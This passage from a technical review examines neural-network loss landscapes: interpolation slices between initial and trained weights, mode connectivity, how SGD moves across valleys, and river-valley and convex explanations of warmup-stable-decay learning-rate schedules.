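The proof idea is to look at the direction of travel $v$ at any point on the curve. If the curve turns by less than 90 degrees in total, every later direction is within 90 degrees of $v$, so every later movement makes some progress along $v$. Those movements add up to the displacement from the current output to the target, so the direction to the target is also within 90 degrees of $v$. A small movement along $v$ therefore brings the output closer to the target.

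A simple example is the two-weight network $y = w_1 w_2 x$. On the line from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(1, 1)$, both weights equal the same value $w$, so the network multiplies $x$ by $w^2$, which rises steadily from 0.01 to 1. The loss therefore falls along the whole line, even though the loss surface has a saddle.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a single example with squared error. Real slices average over many examples, and the loss for some of them may rise while the average falls. Still, the average amount of turning predicted well which trained networks had the property, even where the turning exceeded the theorem's limit.

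This argument does not involve the path that SGD took, and an experiment by Lucas and colleagues confirms that the path is largely irrelevant. They drew lines to one trained solution from 15 random initial settings that were not used in training it. For both a fully connected MNIST network and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the slices behaved like the one from the true starting point. SGD had not followed a path from any of those 15 settings to the solution, so a monotonic slice cannot show what SGD encounters during training. It reflects something broader about the surface between untrained and trained weights.

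### Language models

Slices from random initial weights are rare for language models. Lucas and colleagues include one, for RoBERTa, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models). They trained it twice on Esperanto text, and the loss never rose along the straight line from either starting point to either solution. This appears to be the most recent published example, with none from 2025 or 2026, so the 2014 result seems to be untested on the largest networks now in use.

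Recent work slices these networks' loss surfaces along other lines. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the loss along chosen directions away from an already trained model. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) follows the direction in which the weights change during training. The loss curves more sharply along this direction until progress slows, then flattens considerably. This partly supports the idea of a flatter late phase, but only in the direction the weights travel.

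The nearest recent equivalent is a slice between two stages of training. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) interpolated between pretrained language models and versions trained further to follow instructions. For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss on encyclopedia text changed steadily along the line, by less than 0.1 in total. It rose by about 2.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 to 7.8 for versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extensive further training on code or mathematics. These results show that the loss can rise substantially even between a model and a version trained from it. They do not directly test the claim about obstacles, because the lines begin at a good model and the further training minimized a different loss.

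### Where the long plateau comes from

A long plateau seems like a problem for SGD, since a flat surface doesn't show which way to move. In *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute the plateau to the way a deep network multiplies its weights together.

Take a fully connected network with $r$ layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The last layer also adds a bias, a constant that raises or lowers the score of each class whatever the input. Suppose that the initial weights are small and the initial biases are zero. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, every matrix is then roughly $\alpha$ times its trained value, and so is every bias. The input passes through all $r$ matrices, which multiplies its effect on the output by $\alpha$ each time. The bias enters only once. With ReLUs or no nonlinear function between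 the layers, the output is therefore approximately

$$\alpha^r \times (\text{trained signal}) + \alpha \times (\text{trained bias})$$

where the signal is the part of the output that depends on the input.

Suppose the trained signal favors the correct class by 10 points and the biases favor another class by 1 point.

| $\alpha$ | Signal, 3 layers | Signal, 10 layers | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
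| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With three layers, the signal overtakes the bias at $\alpha \approx 0.32$, but with ten layers it does so only at $\alpha \approx 0.77$. Before that point, the network assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. With ten equally common classes, it gets 90% of the images wrong, the same as random guessing. With $r$ layers, the signal overtakes the bias when $\alpha^{r-1}$ equals the ratio of the bias gap to the trained signal, so the plateau in the error grows with depth.

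The plateau in the error comes from the biases, but the loss has a plateau for a slightly different reason. Halfway along the line, the ten-layer signal is a thousandth of its final size and the biases are modest, so the network gives all classes similar probabilities. Its loss therefore stays near $\ln k$ for $k$ classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. Depth and small initial weights would cause this even without biases.

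The biases differ even when every class has the same number of examples. Wang and colleagues trace this to the order in which the network learns the classes. Under gradient flow, the bias of a class falls whenever the network gives that class more total probability than its share of the data. Suppose a network has learned to recognize one of ten classes and still guesses on the rest. It gives the learned class nearly all the probability on that class's own examples, plus a tenth on the other classes' examples, so the total exceeds the class's share. The bias of the learned class falls, and the other nine rise to compensate. As this repeats, the class learned last ends up with the largest bias. They prove this for a simplified network and well-separated classes. The biases matched the order of learning in small experiments with two and three MNIST digits, though they also found cases where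 the match was not exact.

One experiment kept the trained network the same and changed only how the biases varied along the path, so that a bias in layer $h$ shrank as $\alpha^h$ instead of $\alpha$. This shortened the error plateau considerably but left the loss curve unchanged. The networks at both ends were the same as before, so the long error plateau came from the choice of path between them and not from anything SGD had to overcome. Making the network deeper or its initial weights smaller lengthened the plateaus in both error and loss, and training succeeded in every case.

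The theory does not explain all of Frankle's results. It requires small initial weights, but Wang and colleagues also saw a plateau on CIFAR-100 with standard ones. In a residual network, signals can bypass blocks, so the output no longer shrinks as a single power of $\alpha$. Batch normalization is another complication, because the averages the network stores may not suit the interpolated weights. Lucas and colleagues recomputed these averages at every point. Frankle does not describe doing this, so stale averages may have lengthened some of his plateaus. They are not the only cause of plateaus, since the VGG-16 network that Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 had no batch normalization.

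### Does the shape of the line predict how training goes?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from their slices that the tasks were relatively easy to optimize, and many later papers relied on this link between a slice's shape and ease of optimization. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested it by changing one part of training at a time and comparing the slice with the final test accuracy. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the test loss along the slice. One setting they varied was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Their standard amount gave the best accuracy and a slice with a long plateau.

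| Change to training | Slice | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | Monotonic | Better |
| Start from weights fitted to random labels, without weight decay | Higher barrier | Worse |
| Start from the top of a barrier, without weight decay | Monotonic | Better |
| Use less training data | Monotonic | Worse |
| Use little or no weight decay | Barrier in some runs | Worse |
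| Use more weight decay | Plateau | Worse |

The rows as a whole do not support a link between smooth slices and successful training, although the first three seem to. A monotonic slice can accompany better or worse accuracy, and so can a plateau. Varying the learning rate gives a similar result. A fixed rate of 0.1 or 0.001 gave a monotonic slice, while 0.01 gave a non-monotonic slice and the best accuracy of the three. This also counts against the suggestion by Lucas and colleagues that barriers appear when the weights travel far, because the highest rate should then have produced a barrier.

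However, a network with less data to fit is easier to optimize but usually less accurate on new images, so the 2014 interpretation would predict a monotonic slice in that row. Vlaar and Frankle acknowledge that nobody has settled what "easy to optimize" means. Their results are stronger evidence against using slices to predict accuracy than against using them to judge training difficulty.

Restarting training from a barrier gives more direct evidence about how hard a network is to train. Some runs without weight decay had a barrier on the line from start to solution. Vlaar and Frankle began a new run from the weights at the barrier's highest point, where the loss was higher than at random initialization. The new run trained faster than the original, reached better test accuracy and had no barrier between its own start and solution. But the weights at the top already contained part of a trained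 solution, and other points well along the line worked about as well, so the top of the barrier is probably not special. *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a similar technique that fine-tunes time-series models from a mixture of pretrained and random weights.

They also found that small networks do not always have smooth slices. A network with two hidden layers gave a monotonic slice on MNIST, but the same design, trained with the same optimizer on points arranged in spirals, gave a barrier higher than the initial loss. Lines from unrelated initial weights had even higher barriers, so the agreement that Lucas and colleagues saw between related and unrelated starting points does not always hold.

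Two functions that Wang and colleagues constructed separate the shape of the line from difficulty altogether. Minimizing the first is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Yet from a starting point that anyone can choose without knowing the answer, the straight line to the minimum is convex and falls all the way. The second has two variables and is easy to minimize:

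$$f(x, y) = \left(1 - \frac{y}{3\rho}\right)\left(\rho^4 - 2\rho^2\right), \qquad \rho = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

with $f = 0$ at the origin. Its low ground is a ring of radius 1 around a central hill. The lowest point on the ring is $(0, -1)$, where $f = -4/3$. From $(0.1, 1)$, where $f \approx -0.67$, gradient descent can slide around the ring to the minimum without ever climbing. The straight line passes over the hill, where $f$ is close to 0.

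### Lines and curves between trained solutions

The ring also helps in picturing the loss between two trained networks. In the 2014 experiments, the loss rose along the line between two solutions of the maxout network. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, found that this happens even when both runs start from the same weights and use the same minibatches but different optimizers. High loss separated the solutions for every pair of optimizers they compared. The VGG networks gave different answers on about 8% of held-out images, with error rates of around 11%, so they were not the same network with its units reordered.

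Two papers from 2018 cast doubt on the idea that a barrier on the line between two solutions suggests separate valleys. Vlaar and Frankle recount that Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant low loss between solutions trained from different initial weights. To find such a path, the experimenter adds bends to the straight line and adjusts them until the loss is low all the way along. Goodfellow and colleagues had guessed that such a path might join the maxout solutions.

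The original experiments used image classifiers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) extends the result to small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97. In ten repetitions, the loss stayed below about 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85% along a path between two independently trained networks. This is consistent with the paper's conjecture that good solutions form a single connected region, though no finite number of successful paths could prove it.

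Many of the barriers on straight lines come from the order in which the hidden units are numbered. Swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of 300 units has $300!$ equivalent orderings, a number with 615 digits, so two independent runs will almost never end up with matching ones. Halfway between them, each unit is an average of two units that do different jobs. Researchers therefore reorder one network to match the other before they draw the line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that this method's early successes required very wide networks. For ResNet-20 at its normal width or twice that, they found large barriers even after reordering.

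Transformers allow more changes of this kind. Inside an attention head, for example, one can multiply a matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the next. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied such changes to both networks to make the loss on the line between them as low as possible. They defined the barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends. Between two Pythia language models with a billion weights each, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. A rise of 4.60 in the loss divides the typical probability of the correct next piece of text by about 100, while a rise of 0.23 lowers it by about a fifth. For the largest of three image transformers, the barrier fell from 6.47 to 0.66. Reordering alone had hardly helped. The method also worked for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion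 weights, but it left a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that, in GPT-2 language models with about 30 million weights, bent paths significantly lower the barrier that remains on the straight line after alignment.

These results make it unlikely that low-loss solutions lie in isolated valleys, but they provide little evidence about how SGD reaches those solutions. Unlike SGD, the searches start from two finished solutions and can use measurements of the loss between them. A level path also has only one dimension, so the loss could rise steeply on either side of it, as it does along the trough with two weights.

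### What a slice can establish

A monotonic slice of the training loss is modest evidence that training meets no serious obstacles. Many networks trained with SGD at moderate learning rates have one. In deep networks, though, the loss may be almost flat along most of the line, and Frankle thought it unlikely that an optimizer could use the line. A barrier on the line is weak evidence against the claim, since networks that had one still trained without significant difficulty.

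A slice between the first and last weights gives even less support to the claim that training spends most of its time on flat ground, because it contains no information about time. Slices from known points in the run to the final weights are more useful. In all three of Frankle's larger networks, the barriers on these slices disappeared before the halfway point and stayed absent for the rest of the run. This is the best evidence from slices that training reaches its final valley early.

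Even then, the weights may have far to move, and the solution they will reach may not be fixed. When Im and colleagues switched optimizers three quarters of the way through a run, with training accuracy almost level, the weights ended up at a different solution, separated by a barrier from the one they would have reached without the switch. A line with no barrier can also slope steeply, and it doesn't show how high the weights are above the valley floor.

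Short slices between neighboring points of a run come closer to answering that. *Extra-Merge* (2026) takes such slices for GPT-2 Small, a language model, and measures the loss on held-out text. The loss halfway between two successive checkpoints was significantly lower than at either of them. This dip suggests that the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of a valley, with lower ground between them that the run had not reached. If the weights had been drifting along a flat floor, the loss should have been about the same there as at the checkpoints.

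## Measurements along the training path: moving above the valley floor

Checkpoints are usually many steps apart, so the dip between two of them does not show how SGD moves from one step to the next. In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) took slices as short as a single step. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 on a small version of ImageNet, and a fully connected network on MNIST, all without momentum. For each step, they computed the loss at ten evenly spaced points between the old and new weights. SGD computed each step from a minibatch, but they measured the loss on the whole training set, so their slices show the surface that SGD is meant to descend.

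They also recorded how far the weights had moved from their initial values and the cosine of the angle between successive gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

In a full-batch run of VGG-11, after about 15 steps, the loss along every step fell to a minimum and rose again before the step ended. After about 20 steps the cosine was close to −1, so each gradient pointed almost exactly opposite to the one before. The weights were jumping from one wall of a valley to the other, as $w_1$ does in the two-weight trough, while the minimum along each step fell smoothly from one step to the next.

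SGD with minibatches of 100 gave similar dips, but its successive gradients were much less opposed in direction. After 40 steps it was about 1.7 units from its starting point, compared with 1.4 for the full-batch run. The lowest points of its slices went up and down instead of falling smoothly.

Xing and colleagues also counted the steps that crossed a barrier, meaning that some point between the two ends had a higher loss than both. To measure height above the valley floor, they took the average loss at the two ends of a step and subtracted the lowest loss between them. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with 450 steps per epoch, they found:

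| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that crossed a barrier | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Average height, learning rate 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
| Average height, learning rate 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |

Even in epoch 100, fewer than 3% of the steps crossed a barrier. ResNet-56 had 0, 0, 2 and 23 crossings in the same four epochs. The few barriers that VGG-11 crossed in its first 40 epochs were low compared with the loss at the time.

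This motion differs from exploring the flat bottom of a valley, because SGD crosses lower ground in the middle of a step and ends the step higher up. The weights do get closer to the floor during training. At a learning rate of 0.1, their height above it falls 25-fold between epochs 1 and 100, to 0.0025. Whether that is low enough to count as the bottom depends on how much loss remains at epoch 100.

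### Is the floor really bumpy?

Xing and colleagues interpret the uneven low points as barriers on the valley floor. In their view, a large learning rate helps by keeping the weights high enough to pass over these barriers, which lets SGD travel further and find flatter regions.

The evidence for the bumps is weaker than the evidence for the bouncing. Each step crosses the valley in a different direction, and a large network has many steep directions. Moving to the lowest point on one slice removes only the displacement along that slice. Noise also displaces the weights in the other steep directions, by an amount that changes from step to step, so the low points would go up and down even over a smooth bowl. A full-batch run has no noise to renew those displacements, which could explain why its low points fell smoothly. Because the heights in the table leave out the displacement in the other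 steep directions, they probably understate how far SGD is above the valley floor.

One of their own results fits this simpler explanation. They expected SGD with a small learning rate to run into the barriers on the valley floor and cross them, but it did not. They suggest that SGD found other directions to continue in, but there may also have been no barriers to cross.

The barrier counts are also limited, because they rule out frequent jumps over narrow barriers but not a slow climb over a broad one. If SGD bounced its way over a wide ridge in a hundred steps, the loss could still dip in the middle of every step.

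### Why a cut in the learning rate lowers the loss so quickly

A valley with one steep direction is enough to calculate how high noise holds the weights. Let the loss be $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, and let each minibatch gradient be the true gradient $\lambda w$ plus random noise $\xi_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. One step of SGD gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

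The new noise is independent of the current weight, so the average squared distance from the minimum, $V$, changes according to

$$V_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\, V_t + \eta^2\sigma^2$$

The gradient shrinks $V$ at every step and the noise adds to it. The two effects balance when

$$V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}, \qquad \text{so the average excess loss is} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

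Suppose the curvature is 10, the noise variance is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Then $\eta\lambda = 1$, so a step along the true gradient would land exactly on the minimum. The noise typically makes each step miss by about 0.1, which gives an average excess loss of 0.05. More training at this rate does not lower that average, so the learning curve stays level while the weight keeps jumping around on the valley walls, where the gradient has a typical size of 1.

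With a learning rate of 0.01, the average excess loss is only about 0.0026. After a cut from 0.1 to 0.01, each step multiplies the remaining gap between the old average and the new one by 0.81, so 20 steps remove more than 98% of it. On a learning curve that covers thousands of steps, this drop looks almost vertical.

A quick fall like this suggests that noise, rather than poor conditioning, slows progress late in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had left that question open. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) reports such falls in image classifiers' error on held-out images after each cut in the learning rate. Noise therefore accounts for at least part of the plateau before the cut.

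In a shallow direction with a curvature of 0.01, the formula gives an average excess loss of 0.025 at a learning rate of 0.1, half of what it was in the steep direction. But the weight spreads about 2.2 units from the minimum instead of 0.1. Spreading that far takes on the order of a thousand steps, and settling again after the learning rate is cut to 0.01 takes on the order of ten thousand. So if SGD explores at all, it does so slowly and in the shallow directions, while the sudden drop in loss after a cut comes from the steep ones.

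*A Walk with SGD* measured the cosine between successive gradients, and a fixed parabola does not reproduce the result. In the parabola model, the correlation between successive gradients averages $-\eta\lambda/2$, which depends on the learning rate but not on the amount of noise. In the paper's measurements, changing the batch size changed the cosine, but changing the learning rate hardly did. The learning rate would have almost no effect if the curvature adjusted to keep $\eta\lambda$ about constant, and there is evidence that curvature does tend to stay near the stability limit.

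### Evidence that SGD diffuses at the bottom

The best path measurements in favor of the flat-valley picture come from physicists who study glasses. When a liquid cools suddenly, it may turn into a glass, whose molecules keep rearranging for a very long time without reaching the lowest energy. Such a material "ages": the longer ago it cooled, the longer it takes to change by a given amount. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for aging in neural networks by measuring the average squared change in the weights between step $t_w$ and step $t_w + t$:

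$$\Delta(t_w, t_w + t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w) - w_i(t_w+t)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of weights. They trained four networks, among them a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, ResNet-18 with about 20 million, and a network with one very wide hidden layer and about 300 million. They kept the learning rate constant and in most cases trained long after the network had classified every training example correctly.

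At first the loss hardly changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the networks aged, taking longer and longer to move a given distance. Once the training loss was close to zero, the aging stopped. Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided $\Delta$ by the strength of the minibatch noise at $t_w$ and found that the curves for different values of $t_w$ nearly coincided. $\Delta$ initially grew in proportion to $t$, as it does in a random walk. They concluded that the weights were diffusing at or near the bottom of the loss surface.

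Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown before that to a growing number of flat directions, because they ruled out barriers as the cause. Crossing high barriers would have taken far longer than the networks needed to reach zero loss. The wide network, which has 10,000 units in its hidden layer, also slowed down in the same way, although theory suggests that a network this wide has no barriers to cross. Other researchers' measurements of the Hessian support this explanation, but Baity-Jesi and colleagues did not count the flat directions themselves.

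When they cut that wide layer to 10 units, the network behaved much more like a glass. Its loss settled well above zero, and its movements suggested it was stuck in a poor minimum. The claim that there are no obstacles therefore seems to hold only for networks with more weights than they need, as Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed in 1986.

The diffusion supports describing SGD as "exploring", but it appears only after the network has fitted its training data, so its share of a run depends on how long the experimenter continues training. ResNet-18 did not reach a purely diffusive stage in the time available. For deeper and wider residual networks, the rescaled curves matched less closely, perhaps because the strength of the noise kept changing.

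### Distance that grows with the logarithm of time

Hoffer and colleagues studied an earlier part of training, before the first cut in the learning rate. For ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, they found that the distance from the initial weights after $t$ steps grew in proportion to $\log t$, whatever the batch size. This is much slower than a random walk on a flat surface, where the distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. Between step 100 and step 10,000, logarithmic growth doubles the distance, while a random walk increases it tenfold.

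They explained this by modeling SGD as a random walk on a rough loss surface. Suppose that to move a distance $d$, the weights must pass barriers whose height is proportional to $d$. The time $t$ that noise needs to carry the weights over a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so $t$ grows like $e^d$ and $d$ grows like $\log t$. To check the assumption about barrier height, they measured the loss at 1,000 random points around the initial weights. The typical change in loss did grow in proportion to distance, although these points did not lie on SGD's path.

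This explanation would contradict the claim that there are no obstacles. Xing and colleagues dispute the explanation because they saw almost no barrier crossings. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) adds that a random walk may poorly describe training with very large batches, where the noise is small compared with the gradient.

A later finding undermines it further. Hoffer and colleagues note that the weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, also grow in proportion to $\log t$ when it can separate the classes perfectly. Its loss is convex and so has no barriers, and the weights grow this way even without noise. The earlier one-weight example, $L(w) = e^{-w}$, shows why. Its loss at time $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, so $w = \ln(1+t)$, and the weight slows down because the slope keeps getting shallower. Logarithmic growth is therefore compatible with both rough ground and a smooth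 descent, but not with a random walk on level ground.

The most useful result for the claim about time is that training on the plateau at the initial learning rate continued to improve networks' eventual accuracy on new images for a long time. Neither the training error nor the held-out error visibly improved during this period, and the benefit appeared only after the rate was lowered. Taking fewer steps per epoch also explained much of the disadvantage of large batches. ResNet-44 reached 92.8% accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. With the same number of steps as the small-batch run, and an adjusted learning rate and normalization, the large-batch run reached 93.1%.

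### Rivers in language-model training

Hidden progress during a plateau became practically important in training language models. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate quickly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it over roughly the last 10% to 20%. Xing and colleagues had tried a similar "trapezoid" schedule on image classifiers in 2018. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then drops sharply during the decay. The final loss is often at least as low as with the older cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run.

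Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by supposing that the loss surface is a valley with a river at the bottom. They define a river as a curve in weight space on which the gradient points along the direction of lowest curvature, which is the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. They also assume that, near the river, the curvature is clearly higher in every other direction, the river turns only slowly, and the gradient never vanishes. The loss is then the sum of the loss at the nearby point on the river and the extra loss from being up the hillside.

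The noisy parabola becomes a river valley if we add a second weight with a gentle slope:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = 5\,w_1^2 - 0.01\,w_2$$

The river is the line $w_1 = 0$, and the loss falls steadily along it as $w_2$ increases. Suppose noise with variance 1 acts only on $w_1$, and training starts at $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 0. Each step moves $w_2$ by 0.01 times the learning rate.

| Training | Distance along the river | Loss on the river | Height above it | Average loss |
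|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps at 0.1 | 5 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 5,000 steps at 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps at 0.1, then 20 at 0.01 | 5 | −0.050 | 0.003 | −0.047 |

After 5,000 steps, the run with the high learning rate seems to have made no progress, and the other run has a slightly lower loss. But the first run has moved ten times as far down the river, which shows up in the loss after only 20 steps at the lower rate. It made almost all of its progress during the plateau, even though almost all of the drop in loss came afterward.

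Wen and colleagues prove more general versions of this. Without noise, gradient descent stays close to the river and moves along it at a speed proportional to the learning rate. When the river is straight and the noise acts across it, the average loss sits above the loss on the river by a height proportional to the learning rate, as in the noisy parabola when the rate is small. During the decay phase, this height shrinks with the rate while the weights continue downstream.

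### The evidence for a river

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and saving it after 20 and 25 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. The loss fell and then rose again along the straight line between these two checkpoints. They also trained a copy of the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a decaying learning rate. The loss fell all the way along the line from the start of the decay to its end. These results would be expected if the constant-rate checkpoints were on the valley walls and the decay brought the weights down.

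They traced the valley's shape to differences in how predictable text is. Their model of this is a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. They prove that at the minimum, the total curvature for a city, summed over all directions, is proportional to

$$1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of name $j$. If 99% of a city's residents have one name and 1% have another, this is about 0.02, but if ten names are equally common, it is 0.9. Predictable facts therefore create shallow directions and uncertain choices create steep ones. When they taught such data to GPT-2, the decay phase helped most with the uncertain cities, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between a city's uncertainty and the gain. On the most predictable cities, the network trained at a constant rate did slightly better.

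Another of their experiments is harder to fit into the simple picture. They trained models with 600 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using either a cosine schedule or a constant learning rate followed by a decay, and then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens. The losses were similar at the halfway point, but the models that had spent longer at a high rate did better in the second half. If both schedules end close to the same river and at the same loss, the weights should be at about the same place along it and should improve equally well with further training. Wen and colleagues suggest that training too long at a small rate does hidden damage. If so, a network's position along a single river doesn't fully describe its progress.

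### Tests and extensions in 2025 and 2026

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the slices on a language model with 160 million weights and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. In both networks, the loss dipped between two checkpoints of the constant phase and fell steadily across the decay. Since the valley also appears in an image model, differences between predictable and unpredictable words cannot be its only source. Sharpness rose in both networks during the decay, so the drop in loss did not come from moving to a flatter region.

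They also asked whether the weights head in a particular direction, and found that one direction accounted for at least about 40% of the variance in the weights within each phase. This figure cannot distinguish steady travel in one direction from a random walk, because in a space with very many dimensions, about 61% of the variance in a long random walk also lies along a single direction.

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, plotted the loss of a 210-million-weight language model over a plane. One axis ran from the weights before the learning-rate decay to the weights after it, and the other followed ten optimizer steps. At the start of the decay, the plot showed a valley along the first axis, and by the end it showed only a basin. The local steps were almost perpendicular to the overall direction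 of progress. This is suggestive, but two unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The plot also uses an axis that is known only once training has finished, as the 2014 slices did.

Dremov and colleagues also compared averaging with longer training. They ran the decay phase four times from one checkpoint, each time on different data, and averaged the weights of the four resulting networks. The average did better than the individual networks, as one would expect if they lay on different sides of a valley. But a single longer run on all the same data did better than any average. Averaging cancels displacements across a valley without moving the weights along it, so the loss was apparently lower further along the valley floor. They caution that the result might change with longer training.

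Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, tested how far above the river two optimizers travel. Starting from checkpoints of each run, they trained briefly with a small learning rate that fell to zero, which should bring the weights down the hillside without moving them far along the valley. The loss dropped sharply for AdamW, a version of Adam that language-model developers commonly use, but hardly changed for Schedule-Free AdamW, which builds an average of past weights into its updates. Schedule-Free AdamW apparently follows the river closely at a constant learning rate, but only when its momentum is well chosen. With poorer momentum settings, the brief decay also lowered its loss.

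*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, by Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), proves that in a river valley, a momentum parameter $\beta$ raises the largest usable learning rate by a factor of about $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for the common value of 0.9. At a given learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along a very flat river. It speeds up training mainly by damping the jumps between the walls, which allows larger steps. In small language models trained using SGD with momentum, the largest usable learning rate varied with $\beta$ as predicted. Adam showed a similar trend.

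### Convex theory predicts the same curves

A sudden drop during the decay phase does not require anything as specific as a river. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared the loss curves of language models with a theoretical upper limit on the loss of SGD for convex problems. The shapes match closely, including the drop. For a constant learning rate, the limit on the excess loss after $T$ steps is

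$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1 + H_{T-1}}, \qquad H_{T-1} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T-1} \approx \ln T$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and $G$ is an upper limit on the typical size of the gradient. If the learning rate falls to zero over a fixed fraction of the run, the logarithmic term disappears. For 100,000 steps with a decay over the last 20%, and the best learning rate for each schedule, the final limit is about a quarter lower than with a constant rate.

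The drop is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. A one-weight example is $L(w) = |w|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum. Every step has length $\eta$, so once the weight is near the minimum, it jumps back and forth across it with an average loss of $\eta/2$. Dividing the learning rate by ten reduces this average loss tenfold. The drop occurs here without any noise or river. Schaipp and colleagues saw the same kind of drop in a convex problem with two weights.

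Their theory also predicts that a schedule that lowers the learning rate throughout the run should start about twice as high as one that lowers it only over the last 20%. This was almost exactly right for a language model with 124 million weights, and the change of schedule reduced the final loss from 2.966 to 2.954. The agreement is puzzling because the loss surfaces of neural networks are not convex and the models were trained with AdamW, which the theory does not cover. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain it. Belloni and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At nearly every point they checked, a small step against the gradient would have brought the weights closer to where the run eventually ended, as it would on a convex surface. But any run that follows its gradients reasonably well should tend to have this property relative to its own endpoint.

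The two explanations are compatible, because the two-weight river above is convex, being the sum of a parabola and a straight line. The convex theory mainly weakens the loss curve as evidence for a river, since the curve would look much the same with or without a winding valley. The evidence for a river therefore has to come from the slices, the averaging experiments and the brief decays. Under either explanation, the weights stay above the lowest loss they could easily reach for as long as the learning rate is high, and the minibatch gradients do not vanish.

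### Exploring a floor or descending a slope

The river is flat in the sense that its curvature is low, but it still slopes, like the tilted plane described earlier. Wen and colleagues assume that the gradient never vanishes, and they leave out noise along the river to simplify their proofs. These assumptions make exploration along the river impossible, so their theory cannot be evidence against such exploration.

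Adding that noise to the two-weight river shows how a descent can look like exploration. If $w_2$ receives noise with variance 1, as $w_1$ does, then after $t$ steps the slope has moved it by $0.01\,\eta t$, while the noise has typically moved it by $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The random movement is ten times as large as the steady movement after 100 steps, equal to it after 10,000, and a tenth as large after a million. The point therefore appears to wander over 100 steps, although its descent is clear over a million. These proportions are plausible, because Hoffer and colleagues found the average step to be orders of magnitude smaller than its random part.

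For language models, the evidence favors a valley floor that slopes downward. Longer training reached a lower loss than averaging could, and the loss after a decay phase keeps improving as the constant phase gets longer. Experiments that remove the steep part of each update test more directly whether the shallow directions are responsible for this progress. For small image classifiers that have already fitted their training data, there is little slope left, and the diffusion that Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured is much closer to what Goodfellow and colleagues described. Language models rarely reach that stage. Belloni and colleagues point out that these models seldom see the same text twice and that their loss is still well above zero when training ends.

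## Measuring curvature during training

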